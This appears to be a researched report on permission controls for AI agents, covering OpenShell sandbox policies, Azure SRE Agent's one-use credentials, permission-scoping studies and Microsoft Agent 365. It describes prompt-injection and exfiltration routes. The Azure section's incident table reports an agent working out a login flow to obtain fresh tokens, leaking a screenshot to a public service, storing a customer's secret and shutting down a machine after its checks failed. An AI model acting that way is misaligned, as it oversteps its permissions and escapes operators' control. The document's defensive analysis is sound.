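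The log entry would help an investigator identify which program tried to reach the supplier and when. But the fields that NVIDIA lists don't include the user's request, so they wouldn't show which clerk asked for the invoice or why. OpenShell 0.1.7, released on 3 November, lets sandboxed agents send records of their own steps to the company's logging system, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. An investigator could match those records to the refusals by time. Companies should also check that OpenShell's audit logging is on, because NemoClaw sometimes tries to enable it only when someone inspects the logs or a command fails.

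### Program, destination, method and path

OpenShell allows a connection only if a single block of the policy lists both the program and the destination. If one block lets Git contact GitHub and another lets curl contact the supplier, curl can't contact GitHub. A plain list of addresses would let either program contact both sites.

OpenShell also computes a digital fingerprint of each program the first time it connects. If someone later replaces curl with a different program at the same location, the fingerprint no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection.

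For web traffic, the proxy can then check the method and path of each request. Rules that deny a request override rules that allow it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an agent can read and write on GitHub but can't submit a review of a proposed change or alter branch protections. This suits a coding agent that should contribute work but not approve it. The proxy can also distinguish reads from writes in GraphQL, a query language in which both often go to the same web address.

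The proxy must decrypt traffic to make these checks, and the policy has to enable this. If the line `protocol: rest` is missing, the proxy checks only the program, address and port. NemoClaw's optional rule for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages, works this way because of a compatibility problem. With another setting, `audit`, the proxy records forbidden requests but doesn't block them. Anyone reviewing a policy has to check these settings as carefully as the list of addresses.

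The check on programs works best for a tool that does one thing. NVIDIA's example policy for GitHub also permits Node, which runs JavaScript code. OpenShell can confirm that Node is genuine, but Node's fingerprint is the same whichever script it runs, so a new script written by the agent gets Node's access when Node runs it. NVIDIA promised in its launch post that an agent can install a verified skill but can't execute an unreviewed program. However, the policy format in May listed only the programs that may use each address, not the programs that the agent may run. An unreviewed program could apparently still run and change files in the workspace, although it would have no network access of its own.

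### What subagents inherit

An always-on agent may split a job among subagents, which are other agents that it starts and directs. NVIDIA warns that a subagent can inherit permissions nobody meant it to have. For example, if OpenClaw can access the firm's mail, a subagent that only adds up totals may be able to access it too.

According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's limits on files and network access stay in place when the agent starts other programs or runs code it has written. A subagent inside the sandbox therefore can't get past them by running as a new process. The limits cap what the whole group of agents can reach, but they don't restrict each subagent to the rights its part of the job needs, because the policy format identifies programs and has no entry for a particular subagent. If the same program runs the main agent and all its subagents, the same rules apply to all of them.

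An owner can get closer to least privilege by putting each subagent in a separate sandbox with its own policy. The one that reads invoices could have access to the supplier's site, and the one that adds up totals could have no network access. This takes more work, and someone has to decide how the figures pass from one sandbox to the other. If the second subagent accepts free text from the first, an instruction injected into an invoice could reach it along with the figures, but the second subagent would have no way to send anything out.

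### Version 0.1.0 and later

OpenShell has changed a good deal since the May guides. *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced version 0.1.0 on 28 September 2026, and lists Slack, Gecko Robotics and the electronics-design company Cadence among OpenShell's adopters. The announcement presented OpenShell as combining sandboxes, access control and formal verification, which checks a policy by mathematical proof.

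By October, NVIDIA was describing a separate supervisor for each sandbox. The supervisor checks outgoing requests, while OpenShell's gateway manages the policies and life cycles of many sandboxes. Older guides often describe the gateway as enforcing the network rules. A company can now give teams on shared equipment separate workspaces, permissions and access to services. The supervisor can also apply rules to MCP traffic, such as letting an agent read through an MCP server but not write.

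The supervisor keeps the real passwords and keys for services outside the sandbox. It adds a key to a request only after checking that the agent may contact the service and use that key. Willison's prototype sandboxes handle keys similarly. The May version could already replace placeholders with real keys in some requests.

Connecting a service to a sandbox can add network rules that the operator didn't write, so the operator's own file may be only part of the policy. Anyone reviewing permissions needs to look at the combined version that OpenShell enforces.

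With version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, the gateway no longer starts without a way to authenticate the people and programs that connect to it. This matters because anyone who controls the gateway can change the policies. A week later, version 0.1.7 changed the format of the audit log, so companies have to update any security software that reads the old format.

NVIDIA has also given up sole control of OpenShell. *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) announced the project's donation to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it. The foundation calls OpenShell a "Sandbox project", its term for projects at entry level, which is unrelated to the sandboxes around agents.

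OpenShell is also changing its policy language to Cedar, an open standard, partly because software can always work out how two Cedar policies compare, as Raman explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026). Examples in the older format, including the invoice rule above, may therefore need translating. Raman also expects Cedar to lead to policies that depend on the order of events. Such a policy might block an agent's outside connections once it has opened the payroll file.

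### Data sent to permitted addresses

NVIDIA acknowledges that data can leave the sandbox through any permitted address, as it could in Claude Cowork. OpenShell can narrow the permission by program, method and path, but it can't always distinguish proper use of a service from harmful use.

NemoClaw's default list has this weakness. In May, it included ClawHub, a site where people share skills for OpenClaw, and allowed reading and sending on every path of the site. The agent probably needs this access to find and install skills, but it also lets a new sandbox send data to a public service before the operator has approved anything. The default rule for the npm registry allows only reading.

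Reading also carries risks. CNCF's *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026) points out that agents often act on text they fetched from the internet a minute earlier. A download can bring in a malicious package or an injected instruction. A request to read a page also sends information out, since the address can contain text. Limiting request methods reduces the ways to send data out but doesn't eliminate them.

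NemoClaw's optional presets, which are ready-made rules for common services, open much wider channels:

- **Outlook:** The agent gets access to email.
- **Slack:** The agent can post in any channel that its access token covers.
- **Telegram:** The agent can write to any chat that its token covers.
- **GitHub:** The agent can read and change code and issues.

If the firm applies the Outlook preset so that the agent can collect invoices, the agent may also be able to send the angry letter. A rule on methods and paths could allow reading and block sending, provided that Microsoft's mail service uses different requests for each and the operator knows which ones. A key that permits only reading would be safer, because it would still block sending if the operator made a mistake in OpenShell's policy.

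Another defence is to search outgoing traffic for passwords or personal data and remove them. In September, NVIDIA's OpenShell researchers reported a simple experiment as evidence that doing this at the network layer isn't enough. An agent can describe a secret in other words or store it in a different form, and a filter that looks for the original text may miss it.

### Careless approvals and the policy prover

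Each OpenShell prompt concerns a program and an address, but the operator still needs to know what the address gives access to. NVIDIA gives the example of a content delivery network, a service that stores files for many unrelated websites. If the operator approves its domain for one image, the agent can also fetch anything else stored there, which is hard to tell from the domain name.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by proposing a change to its own policy, which the operator then approves or rejects. This is convenient because the agent often has the context for the blocked action. But a misled agent can write a reasonable-sounding request for access it shouldn't have. Operators who see many such requests are likely to tire of reviewing them, as the people who reviewed Claude Code's commands did.

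NVIDIA's policy prover is meant to give reviewers better evidence. The operator first sets a boundary, a broad limit that no policy should exceed. The prover then compares a proposed policy with it. If P(r) means that the policy permits a request r, and B(r) means that the boundary permits it, the prover looks for an r that satisfies:

P(r) and not B(r)

If no such request exists, the policy stays within the boundary. Otherwise, the prover reports one as an example. Suppose the clerks' firm allows agents to read from suppliers' sites but not to send anything to them. An operator who approves full access to one site would learn that the new policy permits a POST request there, and could correct the rule before loading it.

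The prover does this with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, compares the approach with earlier work on proving properties of access policies at Amazon's cloud division. A proof covers every request that the model of the policy can represent, including those nobody thought to test.

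The prover's value depends on the boundary the firm sets. If the boundary allows agents to send data to ClawHub, the prover will confirm that a policy permitting this is within bounds, even if the data is the payroll file. The prover also can't determine whether the job needs the access that the policy grants. It should catch an operator's mistake, such as granting write access where read access was enough, but only if the boundary forbids writing.

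A company can also take the decision away from individual operators by using OpenShell's global policy, which applies to every sandbox and blocks changes to individual sandbox policies. Approvals work by changing a sandbox's policy, so the global policy should also stop them from widening access. But every agent then gets the same rights, whatever its job, and unexpected but legitimate requests have to wait for whoever manages the global policy. For agents with varied jobs, separate policies checked against a common boundary fit least privilege better.

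### Enforcement in separate hardware

OpenShell's supervisor runs outside the agent's process, but it is still software, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and took control of the computer might be able to change it or switch it off. NVIDIA is concerned about agents that cross a security boundary while completing their assignments. *OpenShell*, an index of NVIDIA's technical posts, refers to recent incidents in which agents got around security controls.

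To address this, NVIDIA proposes the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that combines OpenShell, monitoring software called Sentry, and BlueField-4, a network processor that enforces security rules in its own hardware. Such a processor can sit between a server and the network. If it runs independently of the server's operating system, it can keep blocking traffic after an attacker takes over that system.

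Separate hardware strengthens the boundary but doesn't make the rules more precise. The processor also has to be in the machine, so the design suits company servers much better than the laptops and home computers where many people run OpenClaw.

### A phone outside the policy

A phone paired with OpenClaw may be outside all four of NemoClaw's layers. The file and process rules apply only inside the sandbox, and the network rules apply to connections that programs in the sandbox open. The phone, however, opens its own connection to OpenClaw's gateway, and the gateway sends any request for a photo back over that connection. OpenShell's check on outgoing connections probably doesn't cover that request. That would leave only OpenClaw's own two checks and the phone's permissions to limit it.

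One of OpenClaw's checks depends on settings that the agent may be able to change. To allow photos, the owner adds the camera command to a list in the gateway's configuration. In May, NemoClaw kept that configuration in a folder that the agent could write to by default, so that the agent could install skills and manage its own settings. The opt-in works only if nobody but the owner edits the list, but an agent acting on an injected instruction could apparently add the command itself. It could still take photos only if the phone offered the command and the phone's owner had granted camera permission.

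For always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, NVIDIA recommends locking the configuration after setup so that the agent can't change its own settings and skills. Operators can apply the lock from the host computer, outside the sandbox, without recreating the sandbox. For development work, NVIDIA suggests leaving the configuration folder writable. The owner of a paired phone can also deny camera, location or text-message access on the phone itself, where the sandboxed agent can't reverse the decision. A firm that pairs a phone only to receive notifications has no reason to grant those permissions.

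## Permissions set for each task: Azure SRE Agent and the experiments

An OpenShell policy applies to a sandbox, so an agent working there has the same rights on every job. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent instead receives some rights for a single request. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent investigates faults in a company's cloud services and can restart, resize or otherwise change them. Two Microsoft engineers, Mehta and Agarwal, describe in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) how the agent's design changed after a year in use.

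### Credentials that work once

The agent does much of its work with ordinary command-line programs. One manages Microsoft's Azure cloud, another changes code in Git repositories, and a third controls the software that runs programs across many servers. Each needs its own credential. Microsoft's first design used the simplest arrangement, which was to keep all of these credentials on the agent's machine, ready for any job. The agent runtime, the tools and any code that the model wrote were on the same machine.

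Four incidents led Microsoft to change it. None of them involved an attacker.

| What the agent did | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired in a test, it worked out the login process from the runtime's own code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens | Only the runtime obtains credentials | The model's code now runs on a separate virtual machine, without the runtime or real credentials |
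| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service | A written instruction is enough to keep data in | A network boundary that the agent can't change |
| It came across a customer's credential in a repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, adding a reminder not to use it | A secret is safe if the agent knows not to use it | An internal pilot that removes recognised secrets before the model receives a tool's output |
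| It shut down a virtual machine although the logging service had failed after three of five safety checks | The agent stops when it can't finish its checks | Human approval for every change, with automatic risk scoring in development |

The model's code and tools now run in a micro-virtual machine. Programs there still request credentials in the usual way, but they receive a handle, a string that is useless by itself. Suppose the agent uploads a repair to one branch of a repository. Git gets a handle that works only once and only for this tool call, repository and operation. A proxy outside the virtual machine checks all four conditions before replacing the handle with a real, short-lived credential. If other code copies the handle and tries it on a second repository, the proxy rejects the request.

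Unlike the key proxy in Willison's prototype sandboxes, Microsoft's handle also narrows what the agent can do with the service.

### What stays in place, and what a person decides

The agent still has a permanent account behind the handles. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every agent has its own identity, and whoever creates the agent picks one of two permission levels for it. "Reader" lets the agent examine the chosen groups of cloud resources, and "Privileged" also lets it change them. The level stays the same from one task to the next, so the handles limit each use of the agent's authority but don't set its outer limit.

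A Reader agent must temporarily borrow a user's permissions to change anything. According to Microsoft's instructions, a user clicks "Grant permissions" to lend the agent rights it lacks, and "Approve action" to approve something it already has the right to do. Only users with the agent's administrator role can lend permissions. The result shows who lent them, and the action still fails if that person lacks the necessary right.

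Several people may share one agent, so someone with few rights could use it to do things that only a colleague is allowed to do. This is similar to the problem with the compiler at Tymshare. Microsoft allows the agent to have less authority than the person asking, but never more. Before the model starts to reason, the person's role determines which tools, memories and credentials are available.

At present the agent can read without approval, needs a person's approval for any change, and can't delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that other services depend on. It is building a guard outside the agent that would score each action by the operation, the target and the evidence for the action. Low-risk actions would go ahead and the rest would wait for approval. Ordinary permissions don't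 account for evidence. In the fourth incident, the agent was permitted to shut down virtual machines but hadn't finished checking the one in question.

Microsoft acknowledges that it keeps finding gaps. In one case, the agent could still perform a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an MCP server could quietly expand what it did after the company had approved it. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps. Customers also have reason to check their network settings. Mehta and Agarwal describe outgoing traffic as blocked by default, but Microsoft's network integration page lists "Unrestricted" as the default and recommends it only for short-term tests without sensitive data.

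### Five levels at which rights can shrink

Azure SRE Agent narrows some rights by hiding tools and others by limiting what a particular request can do. There are five such levels, and the clerks' invoice job could use all of them:

| Level | The invoice job |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent has tools for reading mail and editing spreadsheets, but none for sending mail |
| Whether a call is needed now | It can read mail until it has the invoices, and not afterwards |
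| Arguments of the call | It can open only this week's messages from known suppliers |
| Data returned | The mail tool returns the supplier's name and the total, without the rest of the message |
| What a subagent receives | A subagent that adds up the totals gets the figures but no access to mail |

Hiding the sending tool would have kept the angry letter from going out, but the agent needs that tool on Friday to send the spreadsheet to the manager. Limiting the allowed recipients would block the letter and still let the agent send the spreadsheet. Limiting the data that tools return also protects against prompt injection, because a supplier can hardly hide an instruction if the agent receives only a number instead of a message.

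The second level is easy to neglect. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MCP standard recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when needed. That covers adding permissions, but they also have to be removed. *CreepScope* (2026) separates checking each call from removing permissions the agent no longer needs. Even if every call in the invoice job passes its check, the agent might still have access to the mailbox that evening, when a different task brings it to a malicious web page.

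### Predicting permissions from the request

Somebody or something has to work out what each task needs. In September 2026, Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can do it from the request alone. In this design, the agent gets a permission only if three separate checks allow it:

1. The person's department may have the permission at all.
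2. A classifier, reading the task description, predicts that the task needs it.
3. No fixed rule forbids it in combination with the others. One such rule removes web requests when the agent can also read the database, unless the task comes from the data department.

The test used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the main classifier, RoBERTa-large, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. RoBERTa-large is a small language model by current standards, and the company could run it on its own computers. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples, and with a simple model based on word counts.

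| | Word counts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a needed permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Unneeded permissions per task, weighted by risk | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

Of the two language models, RoBERTa-large granted fewer permissions than Claude. A company could prefer either, depending on whether it worries more about excess permissions or failed tasks.

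Noyan also measured how much authority the whole system removed. High-risk permissions counted three points, medium-risk ones two and low-risk ones one, so an agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of these points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Limits based only on role leave an agent with many permissions it doesn't need, because most jobs need only a small part of what a department may do.

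The 84.4% counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. With the department limits and the classifier together, 23% of the test tasks lacked something they needed. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided in advance that practical use required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and a precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

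Every task behind the 84.4% was legitimate, and no agent carried any of them out, so the figure also doesn't show what would happen in an attack. Noyan warns that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker had altered the task description.

The fixed rules were meant for that situation. In normal use, they removed no permissions that the classifier had left in place. With the classifier switched off, they cut the authority of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in the data department. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that acted when the agent tried to use the second permission would avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan didn't test one.

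Some errors occurred because the permissions were too broad. A single "read database" permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so a classifier can't grant access to only the harmless ones. For external email, a fixed allowlist worked better than prediction. In Noyan's simulation, it reduced the share of tasks denied a permission they needed from 21% to 18% and also improved precision.

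### When the agent picks the more powerful tool

Even a well-chosen set of tools can leave an agent with several ways to do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied which one it chooses. The study used 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could finish the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the database and skip those checks. The agent had five turns, and the ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

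Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of needlessly powerful tools. One method made a small Qwen model far better at refusing harmful requests, but its use of such tools rose from 50% to 61%. That makes sense, because the tasks are harmless and give the model nothing to refuse. Training aimed at this habit worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

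In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and tested eight models with the label, with an instruction to use the least privilege, with both and with neither. The first call to each ordinary tool failed, and a second call always worked. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most:

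| | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 77% | 19% |
| Labels | 19% | 73% | 22% |
| Instruction | 10% | 54% | 40% |
| Both | 3% | 39% | 51% |

Labels halved the problem by the benchmark's usual measure, shown in the first column. But that measure excludes anything the agent does after it has tried each ordinary tool, and the second column shows that the agent mostly still used a powerful tool, but later. On DeepSeek-v3.2, labels raised the share of scenarios in which the agent eventually used one from 63% to 71%. The instruction tells the agent to retry at the same level, which these scenarios required. This may be why it did more than labels to keep the agent from using powerful tools at all.

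Labels that gave a response time, which is irrelevant to privilege, didn't reduce the problem on any model, so the models were responding to the privilege information. On two small models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were random, so a model may also follow a wrong label. If a tool's supplier might have a reason to understate the tool's privileges, the labels need to come from someone else.

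Even with the best combination, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool. That figure is misleading for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it often stopped and reported the errors, which counts as not finishing but may be what an employer wants. Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors, and newer models may behave differently. Labels and instructions don't block a model from using a tool, so a company that can't tolerate the direct database change has to remove the tool that makes it.

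### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that enforces rules on the arguments of each tool call. A rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. For the clerk's Friday job, and leaving out some formatting, it could be:

```
allow send_email
when { to = "manager@example.com"
       and attachment = "totals.xlsx" }
```

When the agent calls the mail tool, Progent checks the actual recipient and file name against the rule's conditions and allows the call if both match. It blocks any call that no rule allows, such as an email to a supplier. It then stops the agent, asks the user or returns an error so the agent can try something else. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it. The check doesn't use a model and gives the same answer every time. However, this rule checks the file's name but not its contents, so it would miss salaries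 pasted into the file.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. It may propose changes as the agent learns more, for example when an email from the user's colleague turns out to contain the list of things to do. Progent then uses a solver, as NVIDIA's policy prover does, to compare the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

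A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval unless everything the new policy allows was already allowed. An injected instruction may lead the model to propose a wider policy, but the policy can't widen unless someone or something approves the change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injected instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the figures mainly show how well the model wrote policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed little. Keeping the first policy without updates already reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the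 policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would get far fewer requests than if every call needed approval.

### Privilege as a running cost

Progent decides whether a call is allowed, but the agent plans without considering how much authority it holds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes counting the authority a plan uses against that plan. Its example is a coding agent connected to GitHub with a common type of access token. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

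Under the proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of rights and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires by itself, and the agent can return it early. Borrowed rights use up a budget that refills over time, at a cost per minute of:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the power of each borrowed right, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent keeps asking. The factor s grows as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the example, the combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The factor s is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system never grants a right that would add the third.

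Suppose the agent has to repair a program in a public repository. It has already read untrusted public comments, so it is charged 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code. Permission to change the code as well adds a second element of the forbidden combination and raises the charge to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent borrows both permissions for 20 minutes, the total is 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, then borrows write permission for another six and returns both, the total is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. It also holds write permission for only six minutes instead of 20.

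In a second example, an injected instruction leads the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The system prevents publication by refusing the third element, even after the agent's access to the private code has expired, because it keeps a record that the agent has already read the code in that session. The budget only limits how many private repositories the agent can open and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a leak can take seconds, so a budget does not protect data that must never get out.

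The same memory can block legitimate work. The clerk's agent reads suppliers' mail, which is untrusted, and handles the firm's accounts, which are probably sensitive. After that, it could not email the spreadsheet to the manager unless the owner had approved an exception.

The proposal includes a small simulation but no test on real agents. The October experiment with labels gives some reason to doubt the planning part, since most models that saw a price delayed using the expensive tool but still used it. But those labels weren't tied to a budget. An agent that can run out of budget might plan differently, and nobody has reported testing that yet.

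### If the inferred policy is wrong

When software infers a policy from a request, the policy can grant too much or too little, as Noyan's classifier often did. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Visual Authority Drift* when they had a model infer a fixed policy from the user's instruction and used it to check the permissions that agents chose on a web page. On neutral pages, where one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was already mostly right, the check lowered its share of correct choices from 72% to 38%. On pages that misled the model by highlighting the broadest permission, the check raised that share from 20% to 86%.

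A task may not have a single least permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that two permissions can each be enough for a task without either containing the other. The clerk's agent could get the invoices with read access to either the mailbox or a shared folder, but each exposes things that the other doesn't. A person has to decide which exposure matters more to the firm.

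Manipulation is a more serious worry. Progent and Noyan's classifier both start from the user's request and trust it, which fails if the request is malicious. The Anthropic employee who pasted a deceptive prompt into Claude Code had, in effect, asked the agent to read access keys and send them out. Software that inferred permissions from that prompt might well have allowed both actions.

For these reasons the company should set an outer limit that no request can change, and an inferred policy can then safely remove rights within it. If the inferred policy is too generous, the agent has at most the rights it would have had without the policy. If it is too strict, a task fails or someone has to answer a question. Progent supports such fixed policies and applies them before policies written for the task, and Noyan's department limits serve the same purpose. This protection is only as good as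 the fixed limit, which left 72% of the weighted permissions in place in Noyan's test.

### From tool calls to clicks

Almost all of this evidence concerns typed tool calls. Azure SRE Agent's handles apply to requests with a known destination and operation, Noyan's classifier predicts named permissions, and Yang and colleagues' scenarios offer a choice of named tools. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't handle agents that click on graphical interfaces. They suggest that a policy might one day restrict clicks to a region of the screen, such as one application's window. That would keep an agent out of the mail program altogether, but it might not distinguish between the clerks' two "Send" clicks, which fall in the same window and perhaps on the same spot.

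The study by Wang and colleagues is the exception, and its results are discouraging. They built web pages on which an agent has to grant an app some access, for example to photos or a location, to finish a task. Only the page design changed between versions. On tasks that involved choosing a single permission, when the page both highlighted and preselected the broadest option, three models still completed 98% to 100% of the tasks but chose the smallest sufficient permission in only 12% to 40% of them. The pages used the kind of design that many real websites use to get people to share more than they need to, and contained no attack or hidden instructions.

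The page's design could also interfere with completing tasks. When the page preselected the smallest sufficient permission, one model chose correctly 96% of the time but finished only 64% of its tasks.

The most effective remedy removed the page's appearance from the decision. The agent listed the options as text, and a second model call evaluated them without access to the screen. If their choices differed, both reconsidered. With the misleading design, the share of correct choices rose to between 96% and 100%. This works because a permission page has a few clearly described options, so software can turn it into something like a typed call. A "Send" button, by contrast, doesn't list what it will send or to whom. The method also relies on the agent to carry out the corrected choice, so it improves the agent's judgement but doesn't limit what the agent can reach.

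### Judging a permission system

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and proposes three tests for any consequential action by an agent: whether the company can trace the action to a person, whether it stays within what that person delegated, and whether that person can contest it afterwards. The review found few documented systems that reliably pass all three.

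The experiments suggest some further things to ask of a vendor:

- **How often does the system refuse rights that a task needs, and how often does it grant rights that the task doesn't need?** Either figure alone can look excellent in a useless system.
- **How long do rights last after their last use?** A correct check on every call doesn't answer this.
- **Can the agent get the same result another way?** Microsoft found that it sometimes could, and a "Send" button on the screen is another way around a missing mail tool.
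- **Can the agent change the control itself?** Azure SRE Agent's first design failed on this point.
- **What do many small permissions add up to?** An agent that may look up one salary at a time can eventually collect them all. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems.

Wang and colleagues offer a useful single measure, the share of all attempts in which the agent both completes the task and uses only the rights it needs. For N attempts it is:

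(1/N) × (S₁L₁ + S₂L₂ + … + S_N L_N)

S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. L is 1 if the permissions were the smallest sufficient set and 0 if they were not. With the misleading page design, one model completed 98% of its tasks but scored only 26% on this measure, a gap that checking task completion alone would not have revealed.

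## Agent 365: identifying agents and recording what they do

Mistakes can happen even when permissions are well chosen, and a company that discovers one has to find out who or what made it. Investigators usually start with an audit log, which records who or what took each action, when, and whether the system allowed it.

### Whose name is in the log

A service takes the user's name from the credential sent with a request. If an agent sends mail with a clerk's credential, the mail service records the clerk's name, just as it does when the clerk sends mail by hand. An investigator can't tell from that entry which of them sent the message. The problem is common, since agents often act "with users' own permissions", according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a summary of security announcements at the company's November conference.

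The remedy is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft's version is Entra Agent ID. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, distinguishes three ways for an agent to sign in:

- **Autonomous:** The agent uses its own identity, with no user involved.
- **Agent's user account:** The agent has a user account of its own, like a member of staff.
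- **On behalf of a person:** The agent acts for a signed-in user who has consented, and the records identify both.

An agent acting on someone's behalf has only the rights that both of them hold. If a clerk can't open the personnel files, an agent working for the clerk can't either. Giving the agent a separate identity also lets a company revoke a misbehaving agent's access without locking out the employee.

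This works only when the agent presents its own credential. If Claude clicks "Send" in the clerk's mail program, the mail service receives only the clerk's credential, even if the agent has a separate Windows account. Agent ID therefore helps most with agents that call services directly, and little with agents that work by clicking in a user's programs.

### Registered agents and undiscovered ones

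Agent 365, which became generally available in May 2026, keeps a registry of a company's agents. The registry includes agents with an Entra identity and agents that the company registers itself. Administrators can also connect another platform, such as Salesforce or Amazon Bedrock, and Agent 365 then adds that platform's agents to the registry, along with their owners and tools. In November, Microsoft began giving those agents Entra identities automatically.

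Microsoft (2026) reports that customers have registered more than 50 million agents since May. This figure counts registrations across all customers, so it doesn't show how many of those agents are running or how many other agents are unregistered.

An employee can install an agent on a laptop without telling anyone. Microsoft's security software, Defender, looks for such agents by watching activity on the computers it protects. For each agent it finds, it lists the name, version, vendor, related process, device, user account and discovery dates. It can also show which MCP servers the agent is set up to use and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically.

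Defender then maps what the agent could reach through the user's account. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT desktop app on a computer linked to an Amazon cloud account. The app has no cloud permissions of its own, but it could reach stored files and an encryption key through that account.

Defender recognises only supported products. In late October, Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) counted more than 50 supported agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS. Administrators can find 60 types of agent on Windows, soon to be 65, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a Dark Reading report. These figures count products, not installations, so one type could be installed on thousands of laptops. An agent that a developer wrote at home may not match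 any type. Defender would still detect an ordinary program running but wouldn't list it as an agent.

### Blocking an agent

Administrators can detect more agents than they can block. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) lists 23 agents that they can detect in the admin centre, not the 40 in its title. They can block only seven: Gemini's command-line program and six extensions for the code editor VS Code. Those seven include Claude Code's extension but not Claude Code itself, so a developer who loses the extension could run the same agent from a terminal. In May, Microsoft (2026) offered policies that block "common ways" of running OpenClaw, but not every way.

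Companies can also use the new Intune policy to cut off access to company data from any computer with an unapproved agent. Burgerhout notes that they already do this for computers with outdated systems or no encryption. The measure is blunt because the employee loses access too. The policy can identify software by its MSI product code, which comes from a Windows installation package. An agent installed another way might not have one.

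For agents that a company wants to keep, Defender can check prompts, tool requests and tool results for injected instructions. Administrators can set it to only report what it finds or to also block the action.

Much of this is unfinished. Microsoft's announcements and Nair's instructions give these stages:

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent 365 and its registry | Generally available since May |
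| Defender's discovery of local agents | Generally available since October |
| Local agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | Preview |
| Entra identities for agents from other platforms | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |
| Denying access to computers with unapproved agents | Public preview |
| Defender's checks on running agents | Preview on Windows in late October |
| Intune policies for MXC containers | Rolling out, still in private preview on 20 November |

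A company can therefore count on finding the supported agents, but should treat most of the controls as things to test.

### One email in three logs

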